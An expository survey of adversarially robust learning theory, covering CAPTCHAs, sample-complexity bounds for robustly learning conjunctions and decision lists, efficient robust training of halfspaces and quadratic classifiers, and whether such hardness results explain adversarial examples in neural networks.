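In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues proposed using hard problems in artificial intelligence for security. A CAPTCHA is a program that generates and grades tests that most people pass and current computer programs fail, such as reading a distorted word. In one of their problem families, the program picks a random image, applies a random distortion and asks for the image's label. This closely matches the conditions of the win-win theorem, because the distribution of distortions is public and does not depend on which program will try to read the image, so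 it acts as a single attacker. Von Ahn and colleagues also require an automatic way to generate each problem with its solution, and they note that some hard AI problems do not meet this requirement. If no efficient learner could ever solve such a CAPTCHA, and people's ability to read it counts as the robust classifier, the theorem's argument would turn the CAPTCHA into a one-way function.

However, von Ahn and colleagues mean something weaker by "hard". They call a problem hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that it is difficult to solve. If somebody learns to factor 1,024-bit numbers, cryptographers can switch to 2,048 bits, but AI problems have no such adjustable size. The nearest substitute is to repeat the test, since a program that passes 10% of tests passes two in a row only 1% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues add that many AI researchers expect every such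 problem to be solved eventually. They thought that most AI problems that had been precisely stated and publicised, such as chess, had already been solved. A program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik could already pass the test that Yahoo used about 80% of the time.

This does not undermine their proposal, because a CAPTCHA only has to work while somebody is taking it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. They also describe their own win-win, in which a program that defeats a CAPTCHA solves a useful AI problem. Their proposal is compatible with the optimistic reading, because a task can be too hard for every existing program and still have an efficient learner that nobody has found. Their remark about chess even supports that reading.

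Showing that a natural task is hard in the cryptographic sense would require a family of such tasks that can grow in size, a way to sample them, and a single attack that defeats learners even when they know it and train against it. The best evidence would be a reduction from an established problem such as learning parity with noise. Without a reduction, somebody could publish a cipher built from the task and see whether it survives years of attempts to break it.

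The optimists could settle the matter by finding an efficient robust learner. Otherwise they need to show that natural tasks satisfy the theorem's conditions, which is a separate claim from saying that cryptography in those tasks would be surprising. Robust learning could remain out of reach in practice without producing any cryptography if attackers have to tailor their changes to each classifier, or if learning takes polynomial but impractical time.

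## How hard is it to learn conjunctions and decision lists robustly?

Conjunctions are among the easiest functions to learn, yet learning them robustly can take exponentially many examples under the exact-in-the-ball loss, which compares the classifier's answer on a changed input with the true label of that changed input. Random examples may contain too little information about those labels, so the obstacle is the number of examples needed rather than cryptography or computing time. Pascale Gourdeau, Varun Kanade, Marta Kwiatkowska and James Worrell worked out most of the theory in a series of papers.

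A conjunction outputs 1 when a fixed set of conditions on single bits all hold. It is monotone if every condition requires a bit to be 1, as in "bits 2, 5 and 7 are all 1". A decision list checks conditions in order and outputs the value attached to the first one that holds. A spam filter might use this list: if the sender is in the address book, output "legitimate"; otherwise, if the message mentions a prize and contains a link, output "spam"; otherwise, output "legitimate". This is a 2-decision list, because no condition combines more than two bits. Every conjunction is a 1-decision list that checks the bits in turn and outputs 0 as soon as a condition fails.

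Without an attacker, learning conjunctions takes a number of examples proportional to the number of bits $n$. This follows from the sample bound for finite classes, since there are $2^n$ monotone conjunctions. For 40 bits, about 3,200 examples are enough if the error and the failure probability are both 1%.

### Arbitrary distributions

Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that, with this loss, no learner can robustly learn a class of functions under every distribution of inputs, even if the attacker can flip only one bit, unless the class contains just one function or two functions that disagree on every input. A learner can tell two such functions apart from a single example.

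Any other class contains two functions $c_1$ and $c_2$ that agree on some inputs and disagree on others. A path that flips one bit at a time from an input where they agree to one where they disagree must contain a string $z$ where they agree, followed immediately by a string where they disagree. The proof uses a distribution that concentrates on $z$.

Suppose that the two functions depend on 100 bits, and that each of these bits differs from the corresponding bit of $z$ with probability $10^{-9}$. With probability about 0.90, a million examples all match $z$ on the 100 bits, so the learner cannot tell from their labels which function is the true one, even with unlimited computing time. But the attacker can turn nearly every input into one on which $c_1$ and $c_2$ disagree. As in the earlier example with two equal bits, any classifier then has a robust risk of almost $1/2$ or more against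 at least one of them. If the learner has more examples, a smaller probability than $10^{-9}$ gives the same result.

Ordinary learning is easy on this distribution because both functions are correct on nearly every input drawn from it. Robust learning is hard because the attacker can move common inputs to points where the learner has no data.

### Ten flips under the uniform distribution

In 2019 Gourdeau and colleagues showed that, on uniformly random strings, no polynomial number of examples is enough to robustly learn monotone conjunctions if the budget grows faster than $\log n$. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) made the bound explicit. For every constant $\kappa<2$ and every budget $\rho$ up to $n/4$ that grows with $n$, a robust learner needs at least $2^{\kappa\rho}$ examples once $n$ is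 large enough.

Take $\rho=10$ and two monotone conjunctions, each on its own set of 20 bits. A random input satisfies a given one with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The probability that none of 100,000 examples satisfies either conjunction is

$$(1-2^{-20})^{200{,}000}\approx0.83.$$

In that case every label is 0, whichever conjunction is the true one.

An attacker can make an input satisfy a conjunction with at most ten flips if at least ten of the conjunction's 20 bits are already 1, which holds for 59% of inputs. The attacker can target either conjunction, and the numbers of 1s in the two sets of bits are independent, so on about 83% of inputs ($1-0.41^2$) the attacker can reach a string on which the two conjunctions disagree. The corresponding lemma in the 2022 paper guarantees this for only about half of all inputs, which is enough for the proof.

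If the true conjunction is equally likely to be either of the two, a learner with 100,000 examples has an expected robust risk of at least $0.83\times0.83/2$, or about 34%. Yet a classifier that always outputs 0 has an ordinary error of one in a million.

If there are at most about $0.35\times2^{2\rho}$ examples, or 360,000 for $\rho=10$, they fail to separate the two conjunctions with probability at least $1/2$. This explains the condition on $\kappa$, because for any $\kappa<2$, $2^{\kappa\rho}$ is below $0.35\times2^{2\rho}$ once $\rho$ is large enough. For $\kappa=1.7$, $\rho\ge6$ is large enough.

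Each extra bit the attacker can flip multiplies the lower bound on the number of examples by almost four. At $\rho=\log_2n$ the bound is close to $n^2$, which is still polynomial. If $\rho$ grows faster than any multiple of $\log n$, the bound grows faster than any polynomial. Earlier work by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave a bound of $2^{\Omega(\rho^2/n)}$, which is informative only when the attacker can flip about $\sqrt n$ bits or more, or about 100 bits in a string of 10,000.

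### Up to about $\log n$ flips

Below this threshold, Gourdeau and colleagues have positive results for a broad family, the $\alpha$-log-Lipschitz distributions. In these distributions, flipping one bit of an input changes its probability by at most a factor of $\alpha$. The uniform distribution has $\alpha=1$. If the bits are independent and each is 1 with a probability between 25% and 75%, the distribution is log-Lipschitz with $\alpha=3$. The definition allows some dependence between bits, but it rules out distributions that concentrate on one string, like those used in the impossibility proof.

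For any constant $\alpha$, the ordinary algorithm for monotone conjunctions is robust to $\log n$ flips, given polynomially many examples. The algorithm strikes out every condition that a positive example violates. It never drops a condition of the true conjunction, so the learned conjunction outputs 1 only where the true one does. The proof treats short and long conjunctions separately.

If the true conjunction is short, random inputs satisfy it often enough for the learner to recover it exactly. With $l$ conditions and uniform inputs, each example eliminates a given unnecessary bit with probability $2^{-(l+1)}$. About $2^{l+1}\ln(n/\delta)$ examples therefore eliminate all the unnecessary bits with probability $1-\delta$, leaving no errors for an attacker to find.

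If the true conjunction is long, a typical input violates more of its conditions than the attacker can fix. The true conjunction and the learner's then both output 0 on every string the attacker can reach, so they agree even if the learner has found few of the unnecessary bits.

With 1,000 bits, ten flips, uniform inputs, and a robust risk and failure probability of 1% each, the dividing line is at 35 conditions, because fewer than 1% of inputs violate ten or fewer of them. Recovering a conjunction with 34 conditions takes about 400 billion examples by the formula above. The general constants in the 2019 proof are much looser and give more than $10^{45}$ examples. Polynomial sample complexity can thus be far from practical, even for one of the simplest classes of functions.

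### Decision lists

In the decision-list paper, Gourdeau and colleagues extend the positive result to $k$-decision lists for every fixed $k$. Their learner is again an ordinary one, which Ronald Rivest published in 1987. They run it with a target error much smaller than the robust risk they want, and show that an attacker who can flip $\log n$ bits cannot make the few remaining errors common.

The proof groups inputs by which rule decides the answer in the true list and which decides it in the learned list. Each input in a group fails every earlier condition in both lists and meets the two deciding ones. These requirements form a $k$-CNF formula, which is an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of at most $k$ conditions on single bits. If the two rules give different answers, every input in the group is an error, so an ordinary learner with a tiny error makes each such group rare. The paper's main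 theorem shows that if inputs satisfying a $k$-CNF formula are rare enough, few inputs lie within $\log n$ bit flips of satisfying it. How rare they must be depends only polynomially on $n$ and on the risk allowed.

The proof picks as many clauses as possible that share no bits with one another:

- If there are many such clauses, a random input violates more than $\log n$ of them with high probability. One flip can repair at most one, so the attacker fails.
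- If there are few, they involve so few bits that one can list all possible settings of those bits, and the list has only polynomial length. Every other clause contains at least one of the bits, since otherwise it would also have been picked. Fixing the bits therefore leaves clauses with at most $k-1$ conditions, and the argument repeats until only conjunctions are left.

Each repetition sharply increases the number of examples needed. Gourdeau and colleagues give an upper bound that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the robust risk, with degree of order $8^k(1+\alpha)^{2k^2}$. For $k=2$ and the uniform distribution, this expression equals 16,384, and no one could collect as many examples as a polynomial of that degree requires. The proof uses the ordinary learner as a black box, and they suggest that a learner designed for robustness might need far fewer examples.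 Their lower bound comes from monotone conjunctions and doesn't depend on $k$, $\alpha$ or $\varepsilon$, so the number of examples actually needed for decision lists could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

They also leave open whether an ordinary learner that needs only polynomially many examples always becomes robust to $\log n$ flips under the uniform distribution when it receives somewhat more. Their results for every class they had studied by 2022 suggested that it does, but they had no answer for linear classifiers on bit strings.

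Parity functions are sensitive to flips but easy to learn under this loss, because Gaussian elimination recovers them exactly. The learner then knows the true label of every string, so it is robust to any number of flips. Conjunctions with 20 conditions are harder because they are almost constant, and random examples rarely include the inputs that distinguish them.

### Asking about nearby inputs

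If random examples rarely reach the important inputs, the learner might use membership queries, which return the true label of a string it chooses. If it can query any string, $n$ queries are enough to identify a monotone conjunction. The string of all 1s always has label 1, so the learner changes each bit of that string to 0 in turn, leaving the others at 1, and checks whether the label changes.

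Unrestricted queries can be unrealistic. In 1992 Baum and Lang found that the query images a learner generated for handwritten characters often looked meaningless to the people labelling them. Local membership queries avoid this problem by allowing only strings within a fixed distance $\lambda$ of a training example.

In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) show that such queries leave the $\log n$ threshold for conjunctions unchanged under the uniform distribution. Here a condition may require a bit to be either 0 or 1. As before, there are two conjunctions on separate sets of $2\rho$ bits, but the learner now knows only the sets, not the values the conjunctions require. There are $2^{4\rho}$ possible pairs, and a string with label 0 rules out at most $2^{2\rho+1}$ of them. After $2^\rho$ examples and $2^{\rho-1}$ queries, all with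 label 0, at least a fraction $1-3\times2^{-\rho}$ of the pairs remain. For $\rho=10$, that is more than 99.7% after 1,024 examples and 512 queries.

This argument holds for every query distance $\lambda$ because the learner does not know where to find a string with label 1. Given one such string, it could find all the conditions by flipping the bits one at a time. Gourdeau and colleagues do not have a comparable bound for monotone conjunctions. The string of all 1s always has label 1 for these, so the learner can start from there if it can reach that string.

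A local equivalence query gives the learner more information. The learner submits a classifier and a training example $x$, and an oracle reports whether the classifier agrees with the true function on every string within $\lambda$ flips of $x$. If not, the oracle returns a string on which they differ.

The query distance $\lambda$ must be at least the attacker's budget $\rho$. Suppose every input is the string of all 0s, and the true conjunction requires either the first $\rho$ bits or the first $\rho+1$ bits to be 1. Both conjunctions give label 0 to every string within $\rho-1$ flips, so queries at distance less than $\rho$ can't distinguish them. But with $\rho$ flips, the attacker can set exactly the first $\rho$ bits to 1, where the two conjunctions disagree.

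When $\lambda=\rho$, conjunctions become easy to learn robustly under every distribution. The learner runs the same striking-out algorithm on all $2n$ possible conditions and then queries the oracle about each example. The learned conjunction still contains all the true conditions, so it can be wrong only by outputting 0 where the true label is 1. Each counterexample therefore removes at least one false condition. Once an example has no counterexample, later removals cannot create one, so $m$ examples need at most $m+2n$ queries. For $n=100$, with the robust risk and the failure probability both set to 1%, the learner needs about 11,450 examples, the same as for ordinary learning, and at most 11,650 queries.

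Gourdeau shows in her thesis that membership queries cannot replace this oracle in general. Her example is the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one string. Suppose every input is the string of 100 zeros and the attacker may flip up to ten bits. About 19 trillion strings are within reach, and each membership query tests only one. A single equivalence query for the classifier that always outputs 0 returns the right string if it is within reach.

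On real-valued inputs, even an equivalence oracle may not be enough for robust learning, because a learner looking for a threshold between 0 and 1 can forever receive counterexamples that get closer to the threshold. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore also study attackers with limited precision $\tau$, who may return a point only if the classifier is wrong everywhere within $\tau$ of it. Against an attacker with precision $1/1024$, the best learner makes at most nine mistakes before it settles on a threshold that the attacker cannot exploit.

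Gourdeau and colleagues suggest approximating the oracle with a simulated attacker, which makes the method a form of adversarial training. Under the exact-in-the-ball loss, this also requires the true labels of the altered inputs. A person could label altered photographs, but if the labels come from a medical test, an altered record may not match any patient who could be tested.

### Why robust learning can still cost no extra examples

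These exponential bounds are consistent with the 2026 result of Hanneke and Shaeiri, which uses a different loss, the corrupted-input loss. Under that loss, they proved that robust learning of a class of finite VC dimension needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constants. Monotone conjunctions on $n$ bits have VC dimension $n$, so the result applies to them.

In the example with 20 conditions, ten flips and uniform inputs, the two losses rank the classifiers in opposite order:

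| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Corrupted-input risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-20}$ | 59% |
| The true conjunction | 0 | 59% | 0 |

Under the corrupted-input loss, an example's label is also the correct answer for every altered version of it, but under the exact-in-the-ball loss the learner needs the true labels of strings that may never appear among the examples.

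The two results also set different standards, since Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the learner with the best member of the class, while Gourdeau and colleagues require it to come close to the truth. For conjunctions and bit flips, the best member can be a poor description of the truth. One bit flip can always make an input that satisfies a conjunction violate it, so a conjunction has zero corrupted-input risk only if practically all inputs have the same label. Otherwise, Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee is relative to a best member that itself has some robust risk. In the example, if $n$ is large, the conjunction that requires all $n$ bits to be 1 is close to the best, and it almost never outputs 1. Matching it takes few examples, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know when the 20 conditions hold.

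Gourdeau and colleagues' local-query paper proves that the usual sample-size formula for finite classes also holds under the exact-in-the-ball loss, provided the learner can find a classifier with no robust errors on its training examples. The exponential sample requirement arises because the learner can't check for such errors without the true labels of the perturbed points, and an equivalence oracle removes it. If the true label never changes within the budget, the learner already has those labels, so the two losses coincide and Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound applies to both.

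### Computational hardness under either loss

The choice of loss matters less for computing time. The 2019 hardness proof by Gourdeau and colleagues works for both losses. It assumes only that some task is hard to learn in the PAC model, and turns that task into one that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but hard to learn robustly.

To protect against $k$ flips, the construction repeats each input bit $2k+1$ times and adds a label bit at the end. With $k=1$, the input 10 with label 1 becomes 1110001. A string's true label in the new task is the original function applied to the majority vote in each block, so the last bit doesn't affect it. Up to $k$ flips to an encoded input cannot change any vote, so the true label stays the same and the two losses agree. An ordinary learner can predict the label by copying the last bit.

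We could use an efficient robust learner for the new task to learn the original one. We would train it on encoded examples, then run the resulting classifier on each new input with its bits repeated and a 0 appended. As in the earlier constructions with a label bit, a robust classifier must label that string correctly whatever the true label is.

The number of examples needed to identify a robust classifier does not depend on $k$, because the majority votes turn the problem back into the original one. However, the repetition makes the input so long that the attacker may flip less than a fraction $1/(2n)$ of the bits, which is under 0.5% for $n=100$. Gourdeau and colleagues note that BCH codes, a family of error-correcting codes, can protect against $k$ flips with about $n+k\log n$ bits. For $n=1{,}000$ and $k=50$, that is about 1,500 bits, of which the attacker may flip 3.3%.

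Membership queries do not help if the original task is hard even with them, and such tasks exist if one-way functions do. The label of any string in the new task is the label of its majority votes in the original one, so a learner for the original task could answer the new task's queries using its own. With a budget of one flip, the equivalence oracle that makes conjunctions easy would not help either. For $n=100$, an encoded input has only 302 strings within one flip, counting itself, and the learner already has all their labels.

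## Which linear and polynomial classifiers can be trained robustly in polynomial time?

Efficient algorithms can train linear classifiers robustly when some linear classifier makes no robust errors, and when random noise has flipped some of the labels. Robust training becomes much harder when the wrong labels follow an arbitrary pattern, or when the classifier uses a quadratic polynomial instead of a linear function. All the results below use the corrupted-input loss.

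### Robustness as a margin

A halfspace is a linear classifier. It multiplies each of the $d$ input values by a weight, adds up the products to get a score $\langle w,x\rangle$, and outputs $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of the score. An attacker who may change $x$ by at most $\rho$ in the $\ell_p$ norm can shift the score by at most $\rho\|w\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and some change achieves exactly this. The halfspace therefore withstands every attack on an input $x$ with label $y$ exactly when

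$$\frac{y\langle w,x\rangle}{\|w\|_q}>\rho.$$

The left side is the margin of the example in the dual norm $\ell_q$. The dual of $\ell_2$ is $\ell_2$ itself, and the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values. For example, the weights $(3,4)$ give the input $(2,1)$ a score of 10. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is 5, so an $\ell_2$ attacker must move the input a distance of $10/5 = 2$ to reach the boundary. Their $\ell_1$ norm is 7, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker must lower each value by $10/7$, or about 1.43.

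### Clean data

If some halfspace has zero robust risk, a learner needs weights that satisfy the margin condition on every training example. The average of two such weight vectors also satisfies it, so this is a convex problem. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks it is a linear program, in which each extra variable $u_j$ is an upper limit on the size of $w_j$:

$$y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\rho\sum_j u_j\ge1,\qquad -u_j\le w_j\le u_j.$$

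For 60,000 examples with 3,072 values each, the program has 6,144 variables and 66,144 constraints, which is within reach of ordinary solvers.

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extends this to attackers whose allowed perturbations do not form a ball. The algorithm picks a weight vector and searches for an altered training example that the vector misclassifies. Each such example rules out part of the remaining search space, and the ellipsoid method uses these cuts to find a robust weight vector in polynomial time.

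The search works if a fast procedure, called a separation oracle, can decide whether a given point is one of the attacker's options and, if not, return a plane that separates the point from all of them. If the options form a nonconvex set, an oracle for its convex hull is enough, because a halfspace that is right on two points is also right on every point between them. So the method can also handle rotations of an image if such an oracle is available. The oracle requirement is nearly minimal, because any fast way to compute a halfspace's robust loss yields an approximate separation oracle.

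The learner is proper, and this requires no extra examples. For norm balls, the robust loss of halfspaces has VC dimension at most $d+1$, so halfspaces avoid the problem that proper learners had with the class with weak spots. The 2026 sample bounds of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore improve on the learner's sample complexity by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Random label noise

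Now suppose that each label is flipped independently with probability $\eta<1/2$. The hinge loss, the usual convex substitute for counting errors, is zero for scores above $\rho$ and grows linearly below that. It works badly here because it can penalise a halfspace for being right by a wider margin. For example, suppose $\eta=0.1$ and a halfspace gives an input the right sign with a score of $2\rho$. The loss is 0 if the label is correct and 3 if it is flipped, for an average of 0.3. At a score of $5\rho$ the average rises to 0.6.

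Montasser, Goel and colleagues tilt the loss to remove this effect. For a signed score $s=y\langle w,x\rangle$ they use

$$\phi(s)=\begin{cases}(1-\lambda)(1-s/\rho) & \text{if } s\le\rho,\\ \lambda(1-s/\rho) & \text{if } s>\rho,\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ slightly above $\eta$. Large correct scores now earn a small reward that offsets the cost of flipped labels. With $\lambda=\eta=0.1$, the average loss is 0.18 at both $2\rho$ and $5\rho$, but 1.62 at $-\rho$. Minimising this loss gives a halfspace that, even under attack, disagrees with at most a fraction $\eta+\varepsilon$ of the noisy labels. The running time is polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\rho$ and $1/(1-2\eta)$ for every $\ell_p$ norm. The only loss is in the budget: if the true halfspace tolerates $\rho$, the learned one tolerates $(1-c)\rho$, for any constant $c>0$.

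### Labels that are wrong in an arbitrary pattern

If the wrong labels follow no known pattern, their effects need not cancel on average. The goal is then to compete with $\mathrm{OPT}_\rho$, the lowest robust risk of any halfspace at budget $\rho$. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, show that even coming within a constant factor of $\mathrm{OPT}_\rho$ is hard for proper learners under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, unless NP-complete problems have efficient randomised algorithms. They therefore relax the goal in two ways, asking for a halfspace $h$ with

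$$R_{(1-\nu)\rho}(h)\le\alpha\cdot\mathrm{OPT}_\rho+\varepsilon,$$

where $R$ is the robust risk at the budget in the subscript. The learned halfspace may tolerate a slightly smaller change than the best one, and its risk may be larger by a factor $\alpha$.

The table gives running times for $\alpha=1.1$ and $\nu=0.1$, with inputs scaled to norm at most 1. The lower bounds hold for other constants, described below.

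| Attack | Proper learner's running time | Lower bound for proper learners | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_p$, fixed $p\ge2$ | $2^{O(1/\rho^2)}\,\mathrm{poly}(d/\varepsilon)$ | $2^{(1/\rho)^{2-o(1)}}\,\mathrm{poly}(d/\varepsilon)$ | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $d^{O(1/\rho^2)}\,\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)$ | No $f(1/\rho)\,d^{o(1/\rho^2)}\,\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)$ for any function $f$ | Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis |

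The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that deciding whether a formula with three conditions per clause is satisfiable takes exponential time. The Gap version holds that even distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses takes exponential time.

The algorithm uses an online learner, which sees one example at a time and corrects itself after each mistake. If some halfspace has margin $\rho$ on every example the learner sees, the learner makes at most $M$ mistakes. Mislabelled examples would break this guarantee, so the algorithm guesses which examples to use. It repeatedly picks a random training example that the current halfspace gets wrong and gives it to the learner. As long as the current halfspace makes more than 1.1 times as many errors as the best one, the best halfspace gets at least one in eleven of these examples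 right. All $M$ guesses in a run are therefore right with probability at least $11^{-M}$, so about $11^M$ runs are enough to find a halfspace that makes at most 1.1 times as many errors as the best one.

For $\ell_p$ attacks with fixed $p$, known online learners have a mistake bound $M$ of order $p/\rho^2$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $M$ is of order $(\log d)/\rho^2$, so the exponential factor $2^M$ becomes a power of $d$. With $\rho=1/3$ and $d=3{,}072$, taking $M=1/\rho^2$ for $\ell_2$ and $M=(\log_2 d)/\rho^2$ for $\ell_\infty$ gives factors of 512 and about $10^{31}$. The two bounds on $M$ have the same order at $p=\ln d$, where the $\ell_p$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms differ by at most a factor of $e$.

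### Why the $\ell_\infty$ case is harder

Under the Gap hypothesis, proper learners cannot avoid the extra running time that $\ell_\infty$ attacks require. The proof starts from a problem called Label Cover. In simplified form, the task is to choose a label for each of $k$ points so that the labels within certain groups of $\Delta$ points are compatible. Trying every choice takes time $n^{O(k)}$, where $n$ is the problem size. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm is substantially faster, even if it only has to find an approximate solution.

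Diakonikolas and colleagues encode a Label Cover problem by giving each pair of a point and a label its own input coordinate. The intended halfspace puts weight $1/k$ on each of the $k$ chosen pairs. The main training inputs carry random signs, and compatible labels in a group of $\Delta$ points share a sign. If all the choices are compatible, the score is a sum of $k/\Delta$ random signs, each multiplied by $\Delta/k$, and its typical size is $\sqrt{\Delta/k}$. If none are compatible, the score is a sum of $k$ separate signs, each multiplied by $1/k$, and its typical size is only $1/\sqrt k$. A learner that can detect this difference in margin can tell whether the Label Cover problem has a solution. The margin $\rho$ is of order $1/\sqrt k$, so $k$ is of order $1/\rho^2$, and a learner running in time $d^{o(1/\rho^2)}$ would solve Label Cover faster than is believed possible.

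This bound holds for every approximation factor below 2, but only when the slack $\nu$ in the budget is a small constant. In 2020 Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether a faster learner exists when the slack is large, for example when the learned halfspace only has to tolerate perturbations up to a tenth of the budget.

In this literature, *robustly* can refer to tolerating corrupted training data (poisoning) as well as perturbed test inputs (evasion). *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) concerns poisoning, so it does not change the running times in the table.

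### How much of the hardness comes from the output format?

Both lower bounds in the table apply only to learners that must output a halfspace. The $\ell_2$ bound, from *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019), rules out every constant approximation factor, even if the learned halfspace only has to be accurate on unaltered inputs.

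Improper learners can beat this bound on unaltered inputs. Earlier improper algorithms reach an error close to $\mathrm{OPT}_\rho$ in time $2^{\tilde O(1/\rho)}\,\mathrm{poly}(d/\varepsilon)$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. At $\rho=0.1$, the exponent is about 10 instead of 100. But these algorithms need a number of examples exponential in $1/\rho$, while the proper learner needs only order $1/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$. Their guarantee also does not cover altered inputs, and the 2020 paper lists how fast an improper learner can be in the robust problem as its main open question.

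Some of the difficulty does not depend on what kind of classifier the learner outputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues note strong evidence that no efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing when the best halfspace has no margin and the wrong labels are arbitrary, though this problem is already hard without an attacker.

### Quadratic classifiers

A polynomial threshold function outputs the sign of a polynomial in the input values. For any fixed degree, ordinary learning from clean data is easy, because the polynomial's value at a given input is linear in its coefficients, so linear programming can find coefficients that fit. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) shows that robust learning under $\ell_\infty$ attacks becomes hard at degree 2.

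The difficulty begins with the attack itself. Against a linear function, the attacker moves each value by $\rho$ in the direction that hurts most. Against a quadratic, the values interact. Consider a network of linked points, and let the classifier output the sign of

$$c+\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}x_ix_j.$$

At the input with all values 0 and a budget of 1, the attacker's best choice sets every value to $+1$ or $-1$, which divides the points into two groups. The sum then equals the number of links within the groups minus the number between them. The attacker wins if, for some division, the links between the groups outnumber those within them by more than $c$. Checking whether the classifier is robust at this one input therefore amounts to solving maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of finding the division with the most links between the groups.

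Awasthi and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the attack exceed its budget. They replace each of the $d$ unknown changes with a vector of length at most $\rho$, which gives a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that computers solve efficiently. Its optimum is at least as large as the attacker's true optimum. Projecting the vectors onto a random Gaussian direction turns them back into numbers and preserves the quadratic's value on average, but the largest of these random numbers is of order $\rho\sqrt{\log d}$. The procedure therefore either finds an attack within this larger budget or proves that none exists within $\rho$.

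With this procedure in place of an exact attack, the ellipsoid method learns degree-2 classifiers from clean data. If some degree-2 classifier tolerates a perturbation budget of $\rho$, the learned one tolerates $\rho$ divided by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$. For $d=3{,}072$, $\sqrt{\ln d}$ is about 2.8. Awasthi and colleagues show that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient proper learner can reduce this factor below some fixed power of $\log d$, or even achieve an error below $1/4$ if it must tolerate the full budget.

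Learning a robust classifier can be easy even when checking robustness is hard, since a constant classifier is robust on a data set with a single input. The proof therefore uses order $d^2$ labelled points, chosen so that any robust quadratic classifier must be close to a given one that encodes the hard optimisation problem.

An improper learner, which need not output a quadratic classifier, can easily learn from the same data. If a robust quadratic classifier exists, no altered version of a positive point is also an altered version of a negative one. The learner can therefore store the positive training points and output $+1$ exactly when an input lies within $\rho$ of one of them. The distribution contains only order $d^2$ points, so a polynomial-size sample covers nearly all of the probability mass, and the robust risk is small. The difficulty in this proof thus comes from requiring the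 output to be a quadratic. The cryptographic tasks are hard in a stronger sense, because they remain hard even when the learner may output any efficient program.

### Building a robust learner from an ordinary one

Instead of designing a new algorithm for each class, one could try to reuse an ordinary learner. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, do this with boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one:

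1. List every allowed alteration of every training example, each with the original label.
2. Give all the items on the list equal weight, and run the ordinary learner on a random sample drawn according to the weights.
3. Reduce the weight of every item that the resulting classifier gets right, and repeat.
4. Take a majority vote of the classifiers.

If the list has $L$ items, $112\ln L$ rounds are enough for at least $5/9$ of the classifiers to be right on each item, so their vote has no robust errors on the training data. To make the vote reliable on new inputs, the full algorithm runs this procedure on small subsets of the training data, inside a second boosting procedure. The final classifier depends on only a few training examples, regardless of the number $A$ of alterations available to the attacker, so the sample size does not depend on $A$. For $m$ examples, the ordinary learner runs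 on the order of $(\log m+\log A)^2$ times. Montasser and colleagues prove that some dependence on $\log A$ is unavoidable for a method that uses the ordinary learner as a black box.

The length of the list is the bottleneck. With 10,000 training strings of 1,000 bits and an attacker who may flip one bit, the list has about ten million items and a single boosting run takes about 1,800 rounds. If the attacker may flip ten bits, the run takes only about 7,100 rounds, but the list has more than $10^{27}$ items. With real-valued inputs and a limit on the norm of the perturbation, the list is infinite.

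Montasser and colleagues avoid the list by starting from an online learner that makes a limited number of mistakes. They then need only an oracle that finds an alteration on which a given classifier errs, and the number of calls to it no longer depends on $A$. However, some easily learned classes, such as thresholds on a line, have no such online learner.

When the adversary can flip only one bit, the list of altered inputs is short, but the reduction still does not give an efficient robust learner for the cryptographic tasks in which one flip defeats every efficient learner. The reduction needs an ordinary learner that works under every distribution of inputs, because it trains on the altered inputs and boosting keeps changing the distribution. In those tasks, the ordinary learner relies on the label bit, so it fails once boosting puts enough weight on copies with that bit flipped.

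## Do these constructions explain why real neural networks are fooled?

In their strong form, these constructions probably don't explain why real neural networks are fooled, though a weaker version of the idea remains open. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples might be an unavoidable consequence of the limits on what learning algorithms can compute. Their construction shows that these limits can cause adversarial examples, but not that they do so with photographs.

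### What the thesis implies for practice

In the cryptographic tasks, a small change by the attacker reduces every polynomial-time learner to near-chance accuracy, even one that trains against the attack. If classifying photographs were hard in this way, every defence would score about 10% on a ten-class benchmark, however large the network.

The thesis does not apply to networks that nobody tried to make robust. Ordinary training minimises error on unperturbed inputs, so a network that fails under attack may have learned the easiest rule that fits, like a learner that reads the label bit. A computational barrier would be visible only when people train for robustness and fail.

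### Measured robust accuracy

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3% (a limit in the $\ell_\infty$ norm). The table gives the best entry from selected years, as listed on the leaderboard on 2 April 2026.

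| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
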